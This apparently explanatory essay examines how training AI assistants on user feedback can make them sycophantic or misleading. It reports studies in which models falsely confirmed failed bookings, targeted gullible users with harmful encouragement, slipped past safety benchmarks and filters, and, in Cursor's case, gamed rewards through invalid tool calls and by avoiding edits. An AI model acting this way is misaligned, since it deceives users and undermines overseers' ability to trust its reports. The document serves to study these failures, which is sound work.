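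According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the limits as part of the design, arguing that people who judge a model's answers often lack the time or information to check them. This argument is weak for ordinary RLHF, since a developer would try to avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. It fits the owner's situation better, because neither she nor her assistant can tell from the text of an email whether the courier has confirmed Friday.

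The criticism is also incomplete, because the critics tested their repairs on only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human reviewers. The repaired model still got 28 per cent of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how many of those errors a reviewer would catch. In the programming task, the software had cut off roughly a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense code. But the critics didn't retrain the programming model to see whether the effect would go away.

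They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But they question how strongly standard training on paid reviewers' judgements brings out that incentive, and they see feedback from users as a different and more worrying case.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with the original. It reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent, a 48 per cent increase. In a marketplace test, four kinds of misleading language became substantially more common. In a test of political neutrality, the increases were smaller, at about 10 per cent for weasel words and 4 per cent for statements that are literally true but misleading.

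### Simulated customers and a failed booking

Unlike paid reviewers, users rate answers to their own problems. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen and colleagues, so his doubts about their experiment don't come from disbelief in the problem.

The team had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to simulated users who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained it on those ratings and repeated the process with each new version until satisfaction stopped rising. The conversations covered emotional support, advice about risky actions, political questions and travel bookings.

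In the booking conversations, the booking software returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the assistant mentioned it. The trained model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. This is the unfavourable case again, because the model couldn't make the booking and its only honest answer usually got a poor rating.

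The simulated users in the emotional-support conversations wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to give it. Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic for every user to reward this, so they varied the share who did. Even when only 2 per cent did, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Each description hinted at whether the user was gullible or independent, but the result held when the team removed the hints about gullibility.

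This makes the e and d model worse in a way that an average hides. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users and the error rate rises from 10 to 60 per cent for 20 of them. The overall rate rises by only one percentage point. The other 980 users have no increase to report, and the 20 are the least likely to complain because their approval produced the errors.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. When 2 per cent of the users in training were susceptible, the model's results on these tests did not differ from the original model's.

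The team tried two remedies. Mixing in conventional safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The team also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before training. In the booking task this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Because the filter was a second check that also shaped the training, it lost its independence in the same way as the first.

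All the users in this experiment were simulated, and a small language model supplied most of the ratings. The team calls its set-up for advice about risky actions unrealistic. The models are now old, although Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters showed similar harm. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to identify and mislead a minority of users, provided that minority exists and rewards the behaviour, but it doesn't show how large any such minority is.

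### When the model can't tell users apart

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested what happens if users don't reveal what they want. They trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from zero to half, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used. In half of the posts, readers had judged the poster to be at fault.

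The share of at-fault posters whom the model told they were in the right rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users. With no such users, the model behaved as it had before training. The model also endorsed more of the posters who were not at fault, so it had become more willing to side with posters in general, not less able to tell the two groups apart.

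Asking for honesty didn't help much. When at-fault posters asked to be told directly if they were wrong, their rate of endorsement rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points when they didn't ask. The team could not distinguish the gap between the two increases from zero.

The model went back to targeting users when the simulated users stated their goals during training. It endorsed nearly everyone who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest. So with pooled learning, the florist who wants blunt advice could get a softer assistant because other people wanted comfort. If the product knows what each user wants, he may avoid this, but the people who want comfort get almost nothing but comfort.

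Zhang and colleagues trained small models in simulation, and standard benchmarks again did not detect the change. They also examined empathetic models that other groups had released. Five of the six usable models were more likely than the models they were built from to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The team had predicted that two particular models would show this effect, but only one clearly did.

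### How strongly people reward agreement

All of this would matter less if people mostly rewarded accuracy, and some evidence suggests they favour agreement less strongly than these simulations assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, compared the preferred and rejected answers in three large collections of human preferences, using a grading model to score how far each answer validated the user.

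In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture differences in values. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

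That is reassuring about the average paid rater, but less so about people judging answers to their own questions, as voters in Chatbot Arena do. When users there made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points, while in Community Alignment it was slightly negative. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trust sycophantic models more and warns that users' positive feedback can make models more sycophantic.

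The owner is closer to a Chatbot Arena voter than to a hired annotator. But a delivery date isn't a moral question, and training can still make her assistant much more accurate despite a weak preference for agreement. The effect of that preference also depends on how hard the developer trains on it and what else is in the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, after which the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding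 sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The launch process also had no test for sycophancy.

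OpenAI had to choose between the users' approval and the experts' unease, and it chose the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The experts' judgement was more independent of the training signal than the A/B test was. OpenAI's A/B tests track ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the test partly measured the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. One would expect a good result whether the model had become more helpful or merely more agreeable. The experts had judged the model by talking to it at length, and nobody had trained it on their impressions.

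The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

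Within days, wider use exposed a fault that the small test had missed. That counts against the most pessimistic reading of the e and d model, in which training hides its own errors indefinitely. But the change was sudden and affected many people at once, and OpenAI still had the old version to compare with the new one and restore. An assistant that became more agreeable to one person over six months would offer none of these advantages.

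OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of the launch process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

### Training a coding model every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, trains on live use far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company collects billions of tokens of interactions with its coding model, Composer, and converts users' responses into rewards. Cursor then updates the weights, tests the new version for serious regressions, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

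In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These improvements are modest, and under the e and d model they are also ambiguous. Users may send fewer dissatisfied messages because Composer makes fewer errors or because they notice fewer of them. Similarly, an edit may stay in the code because it works or because nobody has found its fault.

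Cursor also reports two shortcuts that its model, Composer, picked up. One involved the software tools Composer calls to read files or run commands. The training process originally threw away examples with invalid calls, so the model could avoid a bad score on a task it was likely to fail by making an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

The other, subtler shortcut was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The model learned this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Questions are often useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The team noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

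Neither shortcut lowers *e* or *d* in the answers that users judge. One removes failures from the record, and the other reduces the number of attempts. If *n* is the number of answers, total corrections are

$$C = n\,e\,d$$

and an assistant can bring the total down by attempting less. Cursor had earlier trained its autocomplete model, Tab, on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so for the same amount of programming, people would have accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before. If they used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79. The improvement came from leaving out suggestions that they would have rejected.

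That helps with autocomplete, since an unwanted suggestion interrupts a programmer and a missing one does little harm. But in the owner's business, an assistant that avoided complaints by not drafting difficult emails would be a nuisance, even though its approval rate had gone up.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A simulated test records a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object. In their view, each attempted shortcut becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

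That last claim is true, but it assumes the point in dispute. The reward captures what users notice and respond to, usually within an hour of an edit. The argument about bug reports is stronger, and both of the company's examples support it. But people can report only the shortcuts they find, so two discoveries don't show how many others there were. In the case of the clarifying questions, the useful clue was the share of responses with edits, which the reward ignored. The owner could watch similar quantities herself, such as how often her assistant says that a date is unconfirmed.

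### Why stored notes are safer, up to a point

The argument applies most strongly to weights that a developer trains on approval. Such training repeatedly compares many possible answers and makes the approved ones more likely, so it can come to favor answers with errors that people miss. The note "no hedging in client emails" didn't go through this selection; the software saved it because the owner said it. The note may make her assistant state a false date and may make her less likely to notice, but her failure to notice doesn't strengthen the note.

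Notes can still make an assistant too agreeable, even without any training on the user's reactions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages designed to invite agreement and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversations with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. The personas were synthetic and the conversations were fixed in advance, so the models did not learn from approval during the experiment.

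The owner also selects among the notes, because she deletes or rewrites those that lead to errors she notices and keeps the rest. After a year, any faults left in the notes will be ones she hasn't noticed. This is a very weak version of what training does to weights, since there are only 30 notes and she deletes them occasionally. The effect would be stronger if a developer used users' approval of the results to train the background process that writes everyone's profiles.

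Notes and weights can also interact. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model relied on users' descriptions to tell which of them would reward bad behaviour. A memory profile could provide the same information. The researchers suggest that users' feedback could, even inadvertently, train a model to misbehave only for people with a particular profile, such as one stored by ChatGPT's memory feature. They expect the effects to be even worse if each user has separate weights.

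### Errors that come to light later

Training has less to gain from lowering *d* if hidden errors don't stay hidden. Let *s* be the share of initially unnoticed errors that come to light later and get back to the training process. The chance that an error counts against the assistant at some point is then

$$D = d + (1-d)\,s$$

With the error rate fixed at 10 per cent, the effect of halving *d* from 60 to 30 per cent depends heavily on *s*.

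| Share of missed errors that surface later | Corrections per 100 answers at *d* = 60% | Corrections per 100 answers at *d* = 30% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Half | 8.0 | 6.5 | 19% |
| 90% | 9.6 | 9.3 | 3% |

Halving the error rate instead would halve corrections in every row. So when users notice most errors, an assistant avoids far more corrections by being correct than by only appearing correct.

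Code is a favourable case for oversight because a program that doesn't work usually fails when someone runs it, but running it reveals only the failures on the inputs someone tries. The reviewers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues ran the programs and still approved nearly half of the faulty ones the model wrote after training. A security hole may go unnoticed in working code for years, and the assistant will have been rewarded for that code long before anyone finds it.

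Users may also discover an error only after they have rated the answer. The simulated users gave their thumbs-up before leaving home, but a false booking confirmation comes to light at the airport. To use late discoveries, the developer has to wait for them or revise the rewards afterwards, and must be able to trace the failure to the answer that caused it. Cursor expects its model to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours or less often. It says their feedback will be rarer but clearer, because they will be judging a finished result. Users can see some errors in a finished result that they would miss in a single edit, but they also have to give one verdict on hours of work, most of which they haven't watched.

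## Can the user's own standards shift along with the assistant?

The owner notices an error only if she still considers it one. In June her assistant drafted emails like "Hi Raj, I'm sorry, but your order is running a day late. Thanks for bearing with us." By December it drafts "Raj, your order will arrive Saturday, not Friday." She had asked it to stop hedging, but never to stop apologising. Both emails are accurate. In June she would have found the second one rude, but she has since read several hundred like it, and it looks normal to her.

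### Why a slow change can escape notice

Suppose an assistant drafts a user's emails, and their bluntness is scored from 0 to 10. The user reacts to the gap between the bluntness of the current drafts and the bluntness she is used to. If both rise from 3 in one month to 6 in a later month, the gap is zero in both months, and she will honestly report that nothing has changed.

Whether she ever objects depends on the pace. Assume, for illustration, that the drafts get blunter by δ points a week, and that each week *s* moves a fraction α of the way towards them. The gap grows at first and then levels off at

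$$a - s = \frac{\delta}{\alpha}$$

If δ and α are both 0.1, the gap never exceeds one point. If she objects only when the gap reaches two points, she will never object, even though the drafts are 2.6 points blunter after 26 weeks and 5.2 points blunter after a year. She would have objected if the assistant had made the 2.6-point change all at once.

Nobody has measured α for people and their assistants. It is probably larger for tone than for facts, because a user who gets used to blunt emails may stop finding them too blunt, while the date a parcel arrives doesn't depend on what she is used to. But she could also get used to wrong dates, and no longer think one a week is worth complaining about.

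### What might have changed her mind

Her December standard may be the better one. Perhaps clients used to miss the new date because it came after an apology, and they now ring less often to ask. In that case she has learned something about emails and could defend the new style to someone who has never read her drafts. Or she may have come to like short emails because her suppliers write that way, which might have happened without an assistant. The drafts may also have changed her taste simply by making bluntness familiar.

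These explanations can overlap. A good writing teacher changes a pupil's standards on purpose, so proof that the assistant caused the change wouldn't be proof of harm. The cause is also hard to establish. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define an AI system as influencing someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The owner can't make that comparison because she knows only how her preferences developed with the assistant. A researcher could estimate the difference by giving some users an assistant whose style stays fixed, but the result would be a group average and might not apply to her.

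### The June owner or the December owner?

Carroll and colleagues ask what an AI should aim for when the person it serves can change. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, in which a system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Their dynamic reward version lets the scoring change too. It consists of

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

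where *S* is the set of states of the world and *A* the set of actions. Each θ in Θ is a cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. *T* gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change the person as well as her surroundings. *R* with the subscript θ is the reward function she has in that cognitive state.

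Suppose, with invented numbers, that in June the owner scores a month of gentle emails 1 and a month of blunt emails −2. Gentle emails don't change her taste, but two months of blunt ones do, and from then on she scores each month of blunt emails 3.

| Whose taste does the scoring | Gentle, 3 months | Blunt, 3 months | Gentle, 6 months | Blunt, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hers at the start | 3 | −6 | 6 | −12 |
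| Hers in each month | 3 | −1 | 6 | 8 |
| Hers at the end | 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 |

The blunt emails are worse by her initial taste and better by her final taste, whether the period is three months or six. If each month is judged by her taste at the time, they are worse over three months but better over six, because four months of satisfaction outweigh two of annoyance. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

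In the paper's own, harsher example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing some would make him a believer who wants more. The first exposure scores -100 by his current preferences, and each later one scores +100 by the preferences he then has. A system that scores each step by his preferences at the time will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that scores every step by his final preferences has a reason to convert him even when it plans only one step ahead.

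Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him if the system learned them before he was converted. If it learned them afterwards, it will keep him a believer and even try to win him back if he loses interest. The paper calls this lock-in. Serving someone's initial preferences can also leave him with a life he hates. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and then keep him at it.

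The paper compares eight objectives in all, and the other five have faults too:

- The system could use the preferences the person would have had without it. It then gives up on helping her improve on them, and it can still push the would-be poet into misery.
- It could satisfy her current preferences on condition that it never alters how they develop. In most of the paper's examples, that leaves it nothing to do.
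- It could consider only the next response. Clickbait does well by that measure, because the loss of trust comes later.
- A designer could name one set of preferences as the correct one, but someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still lead the person away from it.
- The system could act only where every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if it had done nothing. Often only inaction passes.

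Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept an AI that does very little or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They also argue that some existing training resembles the riskier options. Recommender systems trained on clicks roughly follow the preferences users have when they click, while RLHF roughly follows the preferences raters have at the end, because they look back on a finished answer. Both comparisons depend on simplifications.

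The examples are tiny and designed to expose faults, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. The analysis also assumes that the system knows a person's preferences and how they will change, and the problem would be harder without that assumption.

Some cases are easy even without a rule that always works. Carroll and colleagues note that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without one. The December owner's judgement should count for more on the tone of her emails, because she is the one sending them, provided she has reread some from June and still prefers the new style. The June owner's judgement should count for more if she set a rule because she expected her resolve to weaken. In the paper's example, Alice sets such a rule when she asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and she later asks it to order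 some.

### Evidence that people absorb an AI's judgements

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in which AI systems amplified biases in human judgements, and people who interacted with the systems became more biased themselves. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people, which the researchers attribute both to the systems' exaggeration of the original bias and to the way people perceive AI. Participants were often unaware of the influence. The survey *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes one of the findings, in which an AI amplified a bias towards seeing faces as sad and its users then took on the stronger bias.

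This is the most direct evidence that a person's standards can move towards a machine's. For the assistant's owner, the most important finding is the lack of awareness, because she can't allow for a shift she doesn't know about. But judging faces in an experiment is very different from working with one's own assistant for months, and a preference for short emails isn't a bias in the way that judging too many faces to be sad is.

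Advice about quarrels is closer to ordinary use. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025 version) reports two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined being the narrator of a quarrel that Reddit readers had blamed on the narrator, then read an AI response that either took the narrator's side or didn't. In the other, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

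| Effect of the sycophantic model, compared with the other model | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (7-point scale) | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

The people whose judgement the model had shifted rated it higher than the other group rated their model, and the two groups described their models as objective or fair about equally often. None of the traits the team measured, including personality and attitudes to AI, significantly changed the effect, so users can't assume they are too sensible to be affected.

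The experiment with real conflicts doesn't isolate the effect of flattery, however, because the team had instructed the other model to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both models could therefore have contributed to the gap between the groups, and without a neutral model one can't tell how much of it came from the agreeable one. The higher marks also don't prove that anyone's idea of a good answer had changed, since people may have preferred agreeable advice all along. The version published in *Science* in 2026, which has three experiments with 2,405 participants, reports that a single interaction reduced people's willingness to take responsibility. The speed of this effect is worrying, but it may also wear off quickly.

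### How a perfect reasoner can be misled

A user's standards depend partly on her beliefs. The owner will accept blunt emails more readily if she thinks her clients like them, and she may ask her assistant whether they do. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled this kind of conversation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, assuming a user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

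The simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she states one of them as her opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence in each. The chatbot then draws two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of supporting the true claim and a 40 per cent chance of supporting the false one. When it replies impartially, it passes on one of the two at random. When it replies sycophantically, it gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if that means making something up. She assumes every reply is impartial and updates her belief accordingly. The team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim.

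Each reply multiplies her odds by only 1.5, so to get that far she needs 12 more replies supporting the falsehood than opposing it. An impartial chatbot almost never produces that margin, but a fully sycophantic one did in half of the conversations. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

The team's numbers make it possible to see where the spiral begins. Let *p* be her confidence in the falsehood and *q* the share of replies that are sycophantic. The chance that the next reply supports the falsehood is

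$$q\,p + 0.4\,(1-q)$$

When a reply is more likely than not to be misleading, the replies on average push the user further from the truth. If half the replies are sycophantic, this happens once her confidence in the false claim passes 60 per cent (*p* = 0.6). Two misleading replies at the start raise it to 69 per cent, and the opinions she then states draw more misleading replies.

Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to restrict the chatbot to true facts. This lowered the rate of false certainty but did not remove the effect, because at least one of the two facts supports the falsehood 64 per cent of the time, and the chatbot can choose that one. The second was to have the user allow for sycophancy and estimate how common it was. This helped a great deal, but such users still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies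 were sycophantic. At higher levels the error rate fell again, because constant agreement is easy to detect. Some risk remained even when the remedies were combined. A truthful chatbot misled these wary users more than one that invented evidence, perhaps because selective truths are harder to detect.

No people took part, and the team chose the probabilities arbitrarily, although it reports that the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The chatbot stays equally sycophantic throughout a conversation, so it never learns from the user. Most importantly, the user has no source of evidence besides the chatbot.

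### Ratings in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in actual use. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifiers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The researchers call this disempowerment "potential" because they usually couldn't see what happened afterwards.

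Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 per cent of those about software. The most common way of distorting beliefs was to validate what the user already thought. Users mostly built on this validation and rarely tested it.

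The team then analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. In conversations with signs of actual harm, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but users who had acted on Claude's suggestions and regretted it gave much lower ones.

Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted for them later wrote that "it wasn't me". Their regret is encouraging, because it means they were still judging the message by their own standards. The user might react the same way to a draft that went too far. But if an answer has convinced her of something false, her thumbs-up can't show whether that answer was right.

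Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone's standards over time. They also didn't know how the same people would have rated a different answer. Disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the team couldn't tell whether the models had changed, different people were leaving feedback, or users had grown more open about their troubles.

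The idea that the user and the assistant drift together over the long term is an inference from separate findings. People absorbed an AI's biases in experiments, and a model adapted to one user within 50 exchanges in simulations by Kleine Buening and colleagues. None of these studies followed real people for months with an assistant that was learning from them.

### Friends, clients and outcomes

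The natural reply is that the owner has other sources of evidence besides her assistant. Clients write back, a friend may read a draft, and she will lose business if the emails offend people.

In the model by Chandra and colleagues, an impartial remark from a friend has the same effect on the user as an impartial reply from the chatbot, so outside evidence works like a reduction in sycophancy. If half of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic, the tipping point disappears once two-thirds of the user's evidence comes from elsewhere. Some extra risk remains, but the spiral no longer reinforces itself. A clear outcome shifts the user's view much more than a remark does. If losing a major client is 50 times as likely when clients dislike the emails as when they like them, that one loss cancels nearly ten ordinary replies.

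This works only if the outside sources are independent and she doesn't explain away what she learns from them. Friends can be sycophantic too. Chandra and colleagues mention co-rumination, in which adolescent friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users who adopted false beliefs sometimes lost money or damaged relationships as a result, but most kept believing them. Many had built explanations in which every event confirmed what they thought.

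Outside help is also scarce for some of the people who need it most. Most users who relied heavily on Claude had some human support, but it had gaps, and about a quarter had none left or had rejected it. Some dismissed therapy or family as inadequate.

The owner is much better placed than that, so her clients and friends would probably stop any extreme change in her standards. Her standard for dates is less likely to shift than her standard for tone, because a missing parcel shows that the email was wrong, whatever she has grown used to. Correcting the assistant may also keep her wary about dates. Honeycutt and colleagues report that when a system's answers were plainly right or wrong, giving feedback lowered people's trust in it, whether or not it improved. Giving feedback did not lower trust when the answers were a matter of opinion.

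Other people correct tone less often. A client who finds an email curt will rarely say so, and if he orders less next year, she could explain it in many other ways. A friend who reads one December email with no warning can tell her that it sounds rude, unless the friend has been getting emails from her assistant since June and may have got used to the tone too.

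## Which tools make a user's check stronger?

A friend can tell the owner that her emails sound curt, but not why the assistant writes them that way. To find out, she can start by reading the assistant's memory. A line such as "prefers direct, confident communication" takes a few seconds to read and might explain why six months of drafts have sounded curt.

### Reading what the assistant has stored

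ChatGPT offers users two views of its memory. The memory summary is a page about them in the settings, where they can type a correction or highlight a phrase and correct only that phrase. Sources is a list that may appear below an answer and shows the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that helped personalise it. Depending on the source, users may be able to open it, correct it or mark it as not relevant.

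Neither view is complete. According to OpenAI, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. So memory could be making the owner's emails firmer even if the summary doesn't mention hedging. She can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but that reply may be incomplete too.

Looking at the stored memories is still worthwhile, because users directly request very few of them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 memories about 65 of them. Only 84 of those memories, or 4 per cent, followed an explicit request to remember, save or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar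 share, 4.64 per cent, for 7,051 memory updates.

The 4 per cent figure probably understates how often users ask ChatGPT for lasting changes. Dash and colleagues searched the messages for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "store". "Stop hedging in client emails" contains none of these, so a note saved after it would probably be counted as ChatGPT's own decision, even though the user plainly wanted a lasting change.

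Psychological information appeared in 52 per cent of the memories. Most of it was wishes and preferences, but some was more personal, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. Health information appeared in the memories of 35 per cent of participants, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to store sensitive details unless the user asked. The health figure is approximate because the memories were classified using GPT-4o, whose labels for the legal categories of personal data matched those of human annotators only 74 per cent of the time.

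GPT-4o also judged how well each user's history supported the memories. It rated 77 per cent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. One person had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. At these rates, a list of 30 memories would contain two or three that were weakly supported or unsupported, though GPT-4o rated some memories low only because it had no access to files that users had uploaded.

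The study covers ChatGPT's older saved notes, which a user could review one by one. A doubtful inference is harder to find in the newer profile.

Anthropic's Claude used to condense a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours, but it now saves separate topics as the user chats. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, everything Claude remembers is in a list of short files that the user can read, edit or delete, so a user can check them for a rule about hedging, for example. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. These searches are visible in the chat, but an old draft could influence a new one even if no topic file mentions it.

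Google makes a weaker promise about its assistant, Gemini, which "will try to reference or explain" the information it used from connected sources. If it doesn't, the user can ask.

Even with a complete list of what the assistant has stored, the owner would have to guess how each line affects her emails. She can learn more by making the same request with memory on and then off. ChatGPT lets her set a temporary chat to "Unpersonalized" before she begins, and Google is introducing a switch that turns personalisation off for a single Gemini chat. If the assistant presents Friday as certain both times, its memory is probably not the main cause.

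The model itself may have changed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 that made its answers less wordy, and another on 24 June that made it adapt more when users push back. The model kept its name both times. OpenAI also began rolling out the new memory system on 4 June. If the owner's emails became shorter in June, reading ChatGPT's memory of her would have shown her at most one of the possible reasons.

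### Explanations that a user can correct

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested whether people correct a learning system better when they can see how it reaches its answers. They gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into hockey and baseball. The classifier had learned from only ten messages.

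Thirty-seven participants could correct the classifier only by putting messages in the right folder. The other 40 used a version called EluciDebug, which showed the words each prediction was based on. They could add words, remove them, or drag a bar to change how much a word counted.

The bars worked because the classifier was simple. It estimated how typical a word *w* is of a topic *c* as

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x (p_{xc} + F_{xc})}$$

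where *F* is the number of times the word occurs in messages already filed under that topic, *p* is an extra count that is normally 1, and the sum covers every word the classifier uses. Dragging a bar up raised *p*, so the classifier acted as if it had seen the word more often. Suppose "goalie" has occurred three times under hockey and the whole sum is 200. Its probability is 4/200, or 2 per cent. If a user raises *p* from 1 to 5, it becomes 8/204, or about 4 per cent. The explanation was accurate because the bar the user saw was also the number the classifier used.

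| | Folders only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of how the classifier works (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Improvement in F1 per correction | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1, using a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1, using every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

People who saw explanations understood the system 52 per cent better than those who didn't, and they didn't report a heavier workload. Each of their corrections also improved the classifier's F1 score about twice as much. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a classifier finds the messages on a topic without including others.

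The last row is less favourable to explanations. When the classifiers could use every word, the people who had only sorted messages ended up with the better classifier, because they had labelled almost four times as many messages. After equal numbers of corrections, though, their classifier was never better. So explanations help most when a person has time for only a few corrections, which is usually the owner's situation.

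They also don't help if people overlook them. EluciDebug showed users that folder size affected the predictions, but most participants in both groups got every question about this wrong.

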